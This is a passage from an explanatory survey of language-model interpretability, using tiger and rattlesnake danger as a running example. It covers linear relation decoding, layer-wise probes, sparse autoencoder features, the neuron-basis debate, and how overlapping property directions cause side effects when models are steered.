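Hochman and colleagues then removed as many layers as they could from the subject's processing without losing the answer. The shortest routes they found had about six steps in Llama and eight in Qwen, counting the embedding, and often skipped layers. About 80% of cases also had a second route, usually through deeper layers. Nobody knows whether the models use these second routes in normal operation. Still, the results are evidence against the idea that a fact about rattlesnakes is stored in one layer.

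### When reading out an attribute is nearly linear

Extraction runs through many nonlinear layers, but its overall effect can be simple. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested whether one linear map could replace it. Let s be the subject's hidden state in a middle layer and o the final hidden state, from which the model produces the answer. They approximated o by

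o ≈ βWs + b.

Each entry in the matrix W is a slope, which gives the change in one coordinate of o for a small change in one coordinate of s. The researchers averaged these slopes over eight example subjects, such as eight athletes for the relation "plays the sport of". The list b is constant. The slopes underestimate the size of the change, and the number β corrects for this.

"Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models" tested 47 relations, mostly on GPT-J, and measured how often a linear map applied to the subject's middle-layer vector gave the same first token as the full model for new subjects. The map matched the model for a majority of subjects in 48% of the relations. For companies and their chief executives, no linear method tested matched the model more than 6% of the time, although GPT-J knew 69 of the executives. Applying the map to the subject's embedding instead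 of a middle layer worked much worse, as one would expect if the early layers add the attributes.

A linear readout would also give a property axis in the middle of the model. Let d be the output vector for "deadly" minus the one for "harmless". The logarithm of the odds between these two answers is d · o, and

d · o ≈ d · (βWs + b) = (βWᵀd) · s + d · b,

where Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped. The list βWᵀd is the same for every animal, so it is a direction, and the projection of s onto it determines which of the two answers the model prefers. Jiang and colleagues' argument for linear directions covers only the last layer. Where the readout is linear, it carries such a direction back to earlier layers.

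Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, found that relations in the newer OLMo-3-7B also vary widely in how linear they are. The linear map agreed with the model 87.5% of the time for countries' capitals and 7.5% for people's fathers. They suspected that the difference depends on what the subject's hidden state already contains. To test this, they used the neutral prompt "{} is known for" to estimate which words the model associates with a subject, and noted how highly the model's answer ranked among them. Over 28 relations, this ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with how well the linear map worked, although the ranking used no information about the relation.

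The number of possible answers also affects how well the map works. The map did better than predicted for the gender of first names, which has only two possible answers, and worse for fathers, mothers and chief executives, which have hundreds.

By this reasoning, a linear map should easily recover a rattlesnake's danger, because rattlesnakes are known for it and the answer is roughly yes or no. Their crawling speed should be harder to recover. This is only a guess, because the 28 relations cover people, countries, companies and Pokémon, but no animals. Rohweder and colleagues also chose the layer and β for each relation using the same subjects they scored the map on, which probably inflates the linear maps' scores somewhat.

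### Which layers are easiest to read

Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026), in *Where meaning lives*, trained linear probes at every layer of ten models to predict 58 properties of words, including frequency, concreteness and pleasantness, but not danger or speed. They scored each probe by the share of variation it explained, minus the share the same kind of probe explained with the values shuffled.

For all 58 properties, probes did better when the word appeared in a sentence than when it stood alone. No model's last layer was the best for any property. Word frequency was easiest to read in early layers, and pleasantness and concreteness in later ones.

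The scoring method affects some of these results. The score subtracts the share of variation explained by a probe trained on shuffled values. Those probes did worse than guessing the average, which makes their share negative, so a layer can score higher because its probe fit the shuffled values badly. In the five models that read text in both directions, such as BERT, the last fifth of the layers held 7% of the best results by this score but 30% by plain explained variation. In the five models that predict the next token, it held less than 1% by either measure, so the finding is much firmer for them.

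It makes sense that properties fade in the later layers of a next-token model, because the last hidden state at "rattlesnake" has to predict the word "is", and the animal's lethality helps little with that. Hernandez and colleagues saw a similar decline in GPT-J, where their linear map for the sport an athlete plays worked from about layer 7 to layer 17 and then failed. The decline disappeared when they shortened the prompts so that the sport came directly after the athlete's name.

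*Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models* (2025) found a different pattern for 20 yes-or-no properties of 300 objects. Probe accuracy peaked in layers 2 to 7, fell, and rose again in the last layers. The two results are compatible because accuracy can recover at the end without reaching its earlier peak. Lee and colleagues cite other studies in which sentiment was easiest to read in the middle layers and accuracy for places and dates levelled off about halfway through the model.

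These differences make it hard to name one best layer for danger, but the choice may not matter much. When Tikhomirova and Wulff used words in context, the scores stayed at 80–90% of their peak through much of the network. They also averaged the hidden states of all the tokens in a split word, which is a more serious problem for "rattlesnake". In a next-token model, the hidden state of "rattles" can't contain anything about the "nake" that follows, so averaging probably dilutes the animal's properties.

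### How context moves a property

*Why transformers are obviously good models of language* (2024) proposes treating a word's embedding as its typical meaning, which the layers then merge with the meanings of surrounding words. For "a hungry tiger", this could be as simple as adding a little danger. "A toy tiger" is harder. Suppose the tiger's danger is 6 and the hare's is −6. A toy tiger is about as harmless as a toy hare, so "toy" has to lower the tiger's danger by 12 and leave the hare's unchanged. Adding the same vector for "toy" in both cases can't do this, but a feed-forward network can, because what it adds may depend on the adjective and the noun together.

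Linguists have a similar problem with "fake". *Is analogy enough to draw novel adjective-noun inferences?* (2025) explains that intersecting the adjective with the noun doesn't give the meaning of a phrase like "fake gun", because fake guns are not the things that are both fake and guns. *Is artificial intelligence still intelligence?* (2024) found that language models can judge whether a "fake" something still counts as that thing, even for new combinations, but that their answers don't cover the full range of human answers. That study examined the models' answers, not their hidden states.

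A caged tiger is as lethal as any other tiger but less dangerous to people outside the cage. The axis that Grand and colleagues built from words such as "deadly" and "threatening" mixes lethality with danger, so it's unclear how much being caged should change the tiger's position on it.

Where a property appears also depends on word order, because a next-token model can't use later words when it processes a word. "Caged" can change the hidden state of "tiger" in "a caged tiger", but "cage" can't in "a tiger in a cage". Similarly, the hidden state of "Tiger" in "Tiger Woods" may still represent an animal unless the earlier text was about golf. Without that context, the golfer can appear only at "Woods". Geva and colleagues tested GPT-J on the name of the quarterback Joe Montana. At the end of the name, the highest-scoring words included "football", "NFL" and "quarterback", and none of the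 words listed were about the state of Montana.

*semantic-features* (Ranganathan, Jha and colleagues, 2025) measured how the encoding of "London" shifts between "I sent London the letter", where it sounds like a person, and "I sent the letter to London", where it is a place. It used BERT and similar models, which read in both directions, so that words after "London" could also affect its hidden state. A small neural network, trained on people's ratings of words, turned each hidden state into property scores from 0 to 6, an approach introduced in *A Method for Studying Semantic Construal in Grammatical Constructions* (2023). The scores below come from BERT's layer 8.

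| Property of "London" | I sent London the letter | I sent the letter to London |
|---|---|---|
| has human intentions or goals | 0.89 | 0.48 |
| has a face | 0.71 | 0.19 |
| talks | 0.68 | 0.13 |
| has a fixed location | 1.83 | 3.43 |
| brings a setting to mind | 2.59 | 4.43 |

All five scores moved in the expected direction. Across 450 pairs of sentences, the average shift towards a person or a place was also in the expected direction in almost every layer of the three models, and was largest in layers 6 to 9. But even in "I sent London the letter", London scores higher as a place than as a person, so the context weakened the usual meaning without replacing it.

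The scores come from a nonlinear network rather than a projection, so a change of 1.6 in "has a fixed location" doesn't correspond to a fixed distance along one direction. A test for danger would project the hidden state for "tiger" onto a danger axis in "a toy tiger", "a caged tiger" and "a striped tiger". The striped tiger is a necessary control because any extra word moves the hidden state, and stripes shouldn't make a tiger safer. Researchers would also need people's danger ratings for the whole phrases, since ratings of "tiger" alone would be wrong for a toy.

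### Stored, present or extracted

The question of where a model keeps a rattlesnake's lethality can be about the weights that store the information, the hidden states that contain it while the model processes a text, or the step that extracts it for an answer.

Storage is the hardest to locate. A 2023 study by Hase and colleagues found that researchers can change a fact by editing weights in layers other than those where tracing methods locate it. Hochman and colleagues suggest this is because recalling a fact takes several necessary steps, and editing any of them can change the result. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) adds that multiplication by a weight matrix can be described either as combining inputs or as retrieving stored associations. Whether any test can distinguish the two descriptions is an open question.

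A model may fail to give an answer even when the subject's hidden state contains it. When Hochman and colleagues kept only the subject's finished hidden state and replaced all its earlier ones with those of a different subject, Llama failed on 44.5% of the prompts and Qwen on 56%. In those cases the later tokens also needed information from the subject's earlier layers, so a probe trained on one layer captures only part of the information the model can use.

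A model's hidden states can also contain information that its output doesn't reflect. Hernandez and colleagues wrote prompts that stated a falsehood twice, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and then began the same sentence a third time. On 11,891 such prompts, GPT-J ranked the true answer first only 2% of the time. The linear map for the relation, applied to the hidden state at the last mention of the subject ("England"), ranked the true answer first 54% of the time and among the top three 71% of the time. Similarly, a prompt that keeps repeating that rattlesnakes are harmless might make a model write "harmless" even though the hidden state at "rattlesnake" still has a high projection on the danger direction.

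## Whether a property sits in a neuron, a direction or a set of sparse features

A probe can find a danger direction in the hidden state at "rattlesnake" without showing how individual units contribute to it. The model might have a single unit that responds to danger, many units that each respond to one kind of dangerous thing, or no unit for danger at all, with danger represented only as a weighted sum of unit activations.

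### Why the coordinates of an embedding are arbitrary

In the small table of four animals and four context words, turning all the vectors by the same angle left every dot product unchanged. This is true for any number of coordinates. A rotation is a matrix R for which RᵀR is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector as it is. For any word vector w and context vector c, therefore,

(Rw) · (Rc) = wᵀRᵀRc = w · c.

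The training score of word2vec depends on the vectors only through these dot products, so rotating all of them doesn't change it.

For the invented animals, one rotation puts danger on the first coordinate, size on the second and speed on the third. The tiger goes from (7, 1, 2) to (6, 3, 3) and the rattlesnake from (1, 7, 2) to (6, −3, −3). Their dot product is still 18. Danger was spread over all three coordinates before the rotation, but both versions fit the text equally well. Putting danger on a single coordinate doesn't improve the training score, so a researcher who found it on coordinate 212 would have no reason to expect it there again after retraining from different starting values.

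Researchers could rotate a transformer's hidden states in much the same way if they also rotated the weights that read from and write to them.

### Why neurons are different

In a language model, "neuron" usually means a unit in a feed-forward network. A neuron's activation is the value of its nonlinear function. The neuron multiplies a fixed vector, called its output vector, by this activation and adds the product to the hidden state.

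The rotation argument fails for neurons because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately. Suppose two neurons have weighted sums of (5, −5) and the function replaces negative values with zero, giving (5, 0). If we first rotate the sums by about 53 degrees, they become (7, 1). Neither is negative, so the function changes nothing, and rotating back gives (5, −5) instead of (5, 0), which means the network computes something different. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, call the neurons a privileged basis, meaning that the architecture makes concepts more likely to line up with individual neurons.

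One study compared neurons with the coordinates of the feed-forward network's output, which have no nonlinear function of their own. It tested subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The parents", the model should give "are" a higher probability than "is". The study estimated how much each neuron affects this difference, kept the neurons with the largest effects and set all the others to their average activations. It then did the same with the output coordinates. Equally good results took about 100 times as many output coordinates as neurons. With a better way of estimating the effects, about 200 neurons reproduced the difference almost perfectly.

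The choice of which coordinates to inspect matters a great deal. But researchers can infer little about danger from a count of 200 for grammatical number, because a noun is either singular or plural, while danger comes in degrees and applies to animals, drugs, weapons and roads.

### More concepts than coordinates

Neurons may still mix concepts if the model has to store more concepts than it has dimensions. Superposition is the proposal that models store these concepts by giving them nearly perpendicular directions.

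For example, three coordinates can represent four concepts, with "tiger" as (1, 1, 1), "venom" as (1, −1, −1), "desert" as (−1, 1, −1) and "teapot" as (−1, −1, 1). Each vector's dot product is 3 with itself and −1 with any of the others. The reading for a concept is the dot product of its vector with the hidden state, divided by 3, with any negative result replaced by zero.

| Concepts present | Hidden state | tiger | venom | desert | teapot |
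|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tiger | (1, 1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| venom, desert | (0, 0, −2) | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |
| tiger, venom, desert | (1, 1, −1) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
| all four | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A concept that is present alone can be read back perfectly. When two are present, both readings are weaker, and when all four are present, the hidden state is zero. Superposition therefore works only if most concepts are absent most of the time. Concepts interfere less in longer vectors. Two random directions in 4,096 coordinates typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.016 in magnitude, compared with 0.33 in this example, so a model can fit in far more than 4,096 directions with a little noise in each reading.

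Every coordinate in this example takes part in all four concepts. A neuron that behaved this way would respond to both tigers and teapots, and researchers call such neurons polysemantic. But polysemantic neurons don't necessarily imply superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that a neuron can also mix concepts whose directions are exactly perpendicular but don't line up with the neurons. In the invented tiger vector (7, 1, 2), for example, each coordinate mixes danger, speed and size, even though three coordinates are enough to give each concept its own perpendicular direction.

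Superposition works best for features that are rarely active, such as one for teapots. Properties such as size fit it less well. Every animal has a size, a speed and some level of danger, so all three are present whenever a text mentions an animal.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

If hidden states are sums of a few directions out of a very large set, one could try to recover the set. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to do this. Given a hidden state x, it first computes a strength for every entry in its dictionary:

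f = max(0, W(x − b₀) + b₁).

It then rebuilds the hidden state from the entries' directions d₁, d₂ and so on, each of length 1:

x̂ = b₀ + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ.

The matrix W has one row per entry, and b₀ and b₁ are constant lists. An entry, or sparse feature, thus consists of a detector (its row in W), a direction and a strength on each token. Training adjusts all of these to minimise

|x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ).

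The first term is the error in rebuilding x. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the entries in use. No one specifies in advance which concepts the network should learn.

The penalty shrinks the strengths of graded properties and sets small ones to zero. If a hidden state is exactly s times one entry's direction, the best strength is s − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 2, an animal with a danger of 6 gets a strength of 5, and one with a danger of 0.8 gets 0, the same as a harmless animal. An entry for danger could therefore rank the tiger above a badger but not a slightly risky animal above a harmless one. Some newer designs avoid shrinking the strengths, but they still set those below a threshold to zero.

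The penalty is also lower when one entry represents a whole animal than when separate entries represent its properties. Rebuilding the invented tiger from danger, speed and size takes strengths of 6, 3 and 3, a total of 12. A single entry pointing along the tiger's vector rebuilds it just as exactly with a strength of √54, or about 7.3. If the dictionary has room for a tiger entry, training will favour it, even if the researcher hoped to find an entry for danger.

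### The entry for venomous bites

Neuronpedia, a website for browsing such dictionaries, has one that Andy Arditi trained on the layer 11 hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. It contains 131,072 entries, or 32 for each of the 4,096 coordinates of a hidden state. One entry is labelled "venomous creature bites" and is active on about six in 100,000 tokens.

Language models write these labels. Gemini 2.0 Flash labeled the entry "venomous creature bites", which describes an event, while OpenAI's o4-mini said it detects names of venomous species, such as scorpion and rattlesnake taxa. Both labels are guesses about what the tokens that activate the entry have in common, not measurements of how strongly "rattlesnake" activates it.

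The entry could stand for lethality, for venomous animals or for a topic. If it stood for lethality, it should also be active on "tiger" and "cyanide". If it stood for venomous animals, it should be active on "honeybee", whose sting rarely kills, but not on "tiger" or "cyanide". If it stood for a topic, it should be active on "antivenom" and perhaps on "hospital" in a report of a snakebite. Lethality is the least likely of the three, because both labels restrict the entry to venomous creatures and a rate of 0.006% seems too low for an entry that would also have to cover guns, cancer and car crashes. The labels differ on which of the other two it stands for.

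The words that the entry makes more likely don't help explain what it represents. Multiplying its direction by the output matrix gives code fragments such as "_CSS" and "<footer" some of the highest scores, all about 0.07. If the entry affects what the model writes about snakes, it probably does so through later layers.

Neuronpedia lists other features related to tigers. One, in layer 31 of Llama 3.1 8B, makes "lions", "tiger", "Panther" and "cougar" more likely and "Turtle" and "egg" less likely. It seems to represent big cats, although several of its top words, including "Tigers" and "Lions", are also names of sports teams. Another, from a different dictionary, is labeled "mentions of different wild animals, specifically focusing on tigers". Neither feature's label mentions danger.

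Some entries come closer to representing danger in general. The dictionary with the venomous-bites entry also has one for dangerous natural threats, which Neuronpedia illustrates with wild or prehistoric animals and asteroids. It is active on 0.045% of tokens, over seven times as many as the venomous-bites entry. This entry is the best candidate for something that tigers and rattlesnakes share, but neither animal appears in its label. Neuronpedia also shows a separate entry for the word "sharks" in the same dictionary. In another dictionary, an entry labelled "dangerous animals and hazards" promotes "shark", "crocodile", "predator" and "peligro", the Spanish word for danger. The ten most promoted tokens that Neuronpedia lists for this entry include no tiger or snake.

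Lethality appears most directly in dictionary entries for words about killing. One entry in a dictionary for GPT-2's embeddings is probably for the word "lethal", since on Neuronpedia it promotes that word with a score of 3.70, compared with 1.68 for "deadly" and 1.21 for "dangerous". Neuronpedia also has an entry for layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B that covers terms related to "deadly or lethal situations", but a text can mention a tiger without using any of those terms.

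The labels therefore suggest that a tiger and a rattlesnake activate mostly different entries. They can still have the same danger score. Apart from a constant, the projection of a rebuilt hidden state onto a danger direction u is

f₁(d₁ · u) + f₂(d₂ · u) + … + fₙ(dₙ · u),

that is, each entry's strength times its own projection onto u. Suppose a rattlesnake activates the venomous-bites entry with strength 5 and a snake entry with strength 4, and their directions have danger projections of 0.8 and 0.5. The total is 4 + 2 = 6. If a tiger activates only a big-cat entry, with strength 8 and a danger projection of 0.75, its total is also 6. Danger is then a single direction and a set of sparse features at the same time, although no entry stands for it. Researchers could check this in a real dictionary by projecting all 131,072 directions onto a danger axis and seeing which entries score highest.

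### A thousand animals and fifty attributes

Interpretability researchers have debated a thought experiment that shows why a dictionary of sparse features might never contain both "tiger" and "danger". In it, a model represents 1,000 animals and 50 attributes, such as size, furriness and tail length. Each attribute has its own direction. Each animal's direction is a weighted sum of the attribute directions, so all 1,000 animals lie in the space that the 50 attributes span.

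The model uses directions for specific animals as well as directions for attributes. Some of its computations depend on whether the animal is an elephant, such as retrieving facts about elephants. Others depend on an attribute regardless of the animal, such as connecting a furry animal in the room with allergies. The size direction may even apply to houses and economies.

A hidden state for an elephant can be written as a single elephant direction or as a weighted sum of 50 attribute directions, such as size. Adding the two descriptions together would give twice the vector. A dictionary containing all 1,050 directions, for 1,000 animals and 50 attributes, could give each description half its strength, but then every strength would be wrong. A computation that detects elephants would seem to take half its input from the elephant direction and half from the 50 attributes, and one that reads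 size would seem to depend partly on all 1,000 animal directions.

The sparsity penalty determines whether training describes an elephant with one dictionary entry or with 50 attributes. If the elephant's vector has length 1 and the attributes contribute equally, each has a strength of 1/√50, or about 0.14. Their strengths add up to a penalty of about 7, compared with 1 for a single elephant entry. A dictionary with room for 1,000 entries will tend to contain animals, but a much smaller one has to use attributes. In the larger dictionary, a researcher would find no entry for danger, although a linear probe could still read it and the model might still use it.

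Some researchers argue that a model has no real notion of an elephant if it represents one only as a bundle of attributes. Such a model couldn't change the attributes freely and still represent an elephant, and it would give a rabbit with the same attributes the same vector. These researchers think the attributes are the basic units, because they can vary freely. A separate feature for "elephant" would then repeat a known fault of sparse autoencoders, which can learn one feature for "red triangle" when they should learn "red" and "triangle" separately.

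The defence is that the model can represent a tiny elephant by adding "tiny" to "elephant", as long as it doesn't add many attributes at once. The elephant's own size changes the reading slightly, by about 0.14, much as a cute rabbit reads as slightly cuter than "cute" alone. Treating the attributes as basic also doesn't make the model easier to understand, because each computation that detects elephants would then appear as 50 separate connections.

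If each animal also had a label, a direction of its own that stayed the same whatever the animal's attributes, a dictionary of labels and attributes could describe every elephant, including the tiny ones. But training would still discourage this dictionary, because the penalty is higher for a label plus 50 attributes than for a single entry that represents the typical elephant.

The defence seems right about the limits of a single dictionary. But real models probably do need some kind of label, as the objection claims, since they can write about a harmless tiger while still representing it as a tiger. One way to test how much of a real model resembles the thought experiment is to start with the computations instead of the hidden states, and look for the directions that the model's weights read from. That search could find "tiger" and "danger" in different places.

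Even if a dictionary has a danger entry, that entry may be inactive on some dangerous animals. Suppose one entry stands for danger and another for everything else about rattlesnakes. The penalty for the invented rattlesnake is then 6 for danger plus √18, or 4.2, for the rest, a total of 10.2. With a single entry for the whole animal, the penalty is 7.3. Rattlesnakes are always dangerous, so training can move their danger into the rattlesnake entry and leave the danger entry at zero on "rattlesnake", while it stays active on rarer animals that have no entry of their own. Arora and colleagues, citing Chanin and colleagues, list this effect, called feature absorption, as a weakness of learned dictionaries, along with splitting, in which one concept breaks up into several narrower entries. The separate entries for sharks and venomous bites may be an example of splitting.

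### The return to neurons

Sparse autoencoders became popular because individual neurons seemed too hard to interpret. In 2023, Anthropic rated the interpretability of neurons in a small language model on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median neuron scored 0. In late 2026, several groups argued that researchers had given up on neurons too early.

In many current models, a neuron's activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, treats these two poles separately. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main job, another 7% had two related ones, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Cammarata says the exact figures depend on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what one regards as a single job.

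Much of the essay is about an older image model, InceptionV1, whose last layer had seemed full of neurons that responded to arbitrary mixtures of things. After Cammarata changed the architecture and retrained it on the same data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Versions of the model across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. In the smaller ones, a single neuron covered many kinds of car, while the larger ones had separate neurons for specific cars. If danger in language models works the same way, a small model might have one neuron for dangerous animals, while a large one might represent danger in more detail and across more neurons, with separate ones for venomous snakes and big cats.

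InceptionV1 also had a neuron that responded to both cats and cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks it detected a V shape common to both. Similarly, a neuron that detected danger might respond to tigers, rattlesnakes and asteroids, which would look like an arbitrary mixture to anyone who hadn't thought of danger as the shared property.

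Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor*. The publication also cites an estimate by Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models. Knowing each neuron's main function would still not explain how the neurons work together.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) followed the essay with more systematic tests in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few of many small feed-forward networks, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' activations to zero on each token raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. A neuron has most of its effect when its activation is in the top or bottom 3% of its range.

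For a property with degrees, this result makes a neuron for "very dangerous" plausible, but a single neuron that works as a scale less likely. Such a neuron would have a low activation for the hare, a medium one for the badger and a high one for the tiger, and the model hardly depends on the low and medium values. The order of the milder animals would have to come from other neurons, each strongly active on a different group. But 2.9% is an average over all kinds of text, and fine distinctions between animals could account for part of the loss.

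Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents write a description of each neuron. A judge model given the description could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is too easy to show which property a neuron encodes. Random passages are rarely about snakes, so "snakes", "venomous animals" and "dangerous animals" would all do well as descriptions of a neuron that responds to rattlesnakes. Distinguishing between them would require testing the neuron on passages about grass snakes, which are harmless, and tigers, which are dangerous but not venomous.

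In the reply *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in error to 2.9%. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number in total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The number rose much less in some other families, such as IBM's Granite, where it grew 1.4-fold. The counts show that a "sparse" set of neurons can still be very large, but they don't measure how many neurons encode danger, because the neurons counted support everything the model predicts at a token, including grammar and punctuation.

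In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic in November, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct adds "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its inputs are unrelated, but its output is the same in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

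This figure and Cammarata's 90% measure different things. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* lists several criteria researchers use to judge whether a unit has a single meaning, including a coherent set of inputs, a short description and a single causal role, and argues that a unit can meet one and fail another. A lethality neuron might well fail the first and meet the last, because it would respond to snakes, cats and poisons, which seem unrelated, but have the same effect for all of them, such as pushing the model towards "deadly".

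One neuron may not be enough to represent a property such as danger. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of them represent concepts related to the fact. In a second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they tested neurons as detectors of harmful text. The neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Harmfulness, like danger, takes many unrelated forms, so a trained direction, which can combine many neurons, would probably also rank animals by danger better than the best single neuron.

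Each neuron adds its own vector to the hidden state, so the projection onto the danger direction splits into one contribution per neuron plus a remainder from the other parts of the model, just as it splits into contributions from sparse features. To measure how widely danger is spread across neurons, researchers could take the difference in this projection between "tiger" and "hare", rank the neurons by how much they contribute to it, and count how many it takes to reach half. Repeating this for "rattlesnake" and "grass snake" would show whether the same neurons contribute or whether each kind of animal has its own.

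## How property directions overlap and what happens when a vector is moved

The invented directions for danger, speed and size are at right angles to each other, so moving an animal's vector along the danger direction doesn't change its speed or size. In real models, property directions often aren't perpendicular. Strong animals tend to be large, and many are dangerous, so a strength direction built from opposite words would probably point partly towards both size and danger.

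Suppose the strength direction is 0.6 times the danger direction plus 0.8 times the size direction. It has length 1, and its cosine similarity is 0.6 with danger, 0.8 with size and 0 with speed. The tiger's strength is then 0.6 × 6 + 0.8 × 3 = 6, the rattlesnake's is 1.2 and the hare's is −6.

If we add 5 times the danger direction to the hare's vector, its danger rises from −6 to −1. Its strength rises too, from −6 to −3, while its speed stays at 3. For any two directions u and v of length 1, moving a vector x by c along u gives

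(x + cu) · v = x · v + c(u · v).

The projection on v therefore shifts by c times the cosine similarity of the two directions, which here is 5 × 0.6 = 3.

We could keep the hare's strength constant by moving its vector along 0.8 times danger minus 0.6 times size. A step of 6.25 raises its danger by 5 but also lowers its size by 3.75. Strength depends entirely on danger and size in this example, so no step can change only one of the three.

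### How much the axes overlap

Kozlowski and colleagues measured such overlaps in the embedding matrices of three Gemma 3 models, with 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters. They compared their opposite-word axes with the survey by Boutyline and Johnston. They dropped 59 words that were not single tokens and 12 scales that were redundant or hard to measure, which left 301 words and 28 scales, including kind–cruel and fast–slow. Correlations with people's ratings ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 in Gemma 3 and were similar but somewhat weaker in Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models.

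Many pairs of axes were almost perpendicular, with cosine similarities below 0.05, but many others had values between 0.1 and 0.3, well above those typical of random directions. The overlaps also follow people's associations. People who rate something as soft tend to rate it as kind, and across all pairs of scales, the cosine similarity of the two axes correlated at 0.76 with the correlation between people's ratings on the two scales.

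Two axes with a cosine similarity of 0.3 are still mostly separate, because only 9% of one axis's squared length lies along the other. But small overlaps among many axes add up. The first three principal components of the words' scores held 40 to 55% of the variance, compared with the roughly 11% they would hold if the 28 scales were unrelated.

Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, used hidden states instead of embeddings, taking them from layer 8 of Llama 3.2 3B (30% of the way through the model) and layer 40 of Llama 3.1 70B (halfway through). To get a word's vector, they put the word into four prompts, such as a request to define it, and averaged the hidden states over all the tokens. This let them use all 360 words, including those the tokenizer splits, on 32 scales.

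The correlations with people's ratings ranged from just above 0.3 to above 0.8 and were slightly higher in the smaller model. The first three components of the axes themselves accounted for over 45% of the variance in the 3B model and over 33% in the 70B model, compared with 9% for 32 perpendicular axes of equal length. The axes seem to overlap less in the larger model, though the two measurements also come from different depths.

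### Osgood's three scales

Psychologists often call Osgood's three scales evaluation (good or bad), potency (strong or weak) and activity (active or passive). Kozlowski and colleagues compared the components of the survey with those of the Gemma embeddings by looking at the words at either end of each.

| Component | Survey ratings | Gemma 3 embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "fraud", "thief" to "graceful", "peace" | mainly the bad–good scale |
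| 2 | "lazy", "soft" to "sword", "army" | "plain", "slow", "base" to "spicy", "fiery", "charming" |
| 3 | "plain", "chair", "box" to "tornado", "child", "puppies" | "calm", "slow" to "rapid", "danger" |

The first component is evaluation in both the survey and Gemma, and the third is roughly activity. The second components match only loosely. In the survey, the second component separates weak things from powerful ones, although the passive–active and slow–fast scales contribute most to it. In Gemma, it runs from bland to colourful, which Kozlowski and colleagues call "vibrancy", and potency has no component of its own.

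In the hidden states, too, only the first component closely matched its counterpart in the survey. Kozlowski and Boutyline then rotated both sets of three components to match as closely as possible, and found high correlations for all three. This suggests that the two sets span much of the same three-dimensional space, even if the individual components differ. However, because the rotation maximizes the match and there are only 32 scales, some of the agreement would arise by chance.

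The third component is the most relevant to the tiger and the rattlesnake because "danger" and "rapid" are at the same end of it. If animal embeddings follow this pattern, a danger axis would point partly towards speed, and moving the rattlesnake's vector towards danger would also move it towards speed.

### Side effects of steering

Researchers call it steering when they add a direction to a vector inside a model to change what the model does. Both studies set the size of the step in proportion to the length of the vector:

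w′ = w + α|w|u,

where w is the original embedding or hidden state, u is a direction of length 1 and α is the strength. With α = 0.33, the invented tiger, whose vector is 7.3 long, moves by 2.4. If α is too large, the model starts to produce incoherent text.

In the embedding study, Kozlowski and colleagues set α to 0.35 and rescaled the moved vector to its original length. They then asked the model which of two opposite words it associated more with the word whose vector they had moved. In one example, they moved "winter" towards "beautiful" and measured whether the model became more likely to answer "kind" than "cruel". They averaged the probabilities over ten pairs of opposites per scale, with each pair in both orders.

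Steering a vector along one property's axis also shifted the models' answers about other properties, and the shifts grew with the cosine similarity between the two axes. For the most closely aligned pairs in the 1B model, the answers shifted by about 10 percentage points on average. The shifts were smaller in the 12B and 27B models but followed the same pattern.

The formula for overlapping directions predicts this, but the model may instead have learned that beautiful things are often kind, and infer kindness in a later layer from the added beauty. The same association in text would also make the two axes overlap, so the side effect would grow with cosine similarity even if the overlap did not cause it. One could test this by removing the part of the beauty direction along the kindness axis before steering. If "winter" still becomes kinder, the later layers are causing the change.

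Kozlowski and Boutyline steered the hidden states only at the word under discussion, so they did not push the answer directly. Side effects again grew with cosine similarity. They were much smaller in the 70B model, but the effect on the intended property was also about ten times smaller. Kozlowski and Boutyline conclude that the larger model is harder to steer and that its axes are not necessarily more independent.

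Part of the difference could come from measuring probabilities instead of log-odds. A shift of 1 in the log-odds raises a probability of 50% to 73%, but raises a probability of 99% only to 99.6%. Kozlowski and Boutyline found that many side effects in a small Qwen model had seemed close to zero but were substantial when measured in log-odds. If the 70B Llama is more certain of its answers than the 3B one, measuring probabilities would make it look less steerable than it is.

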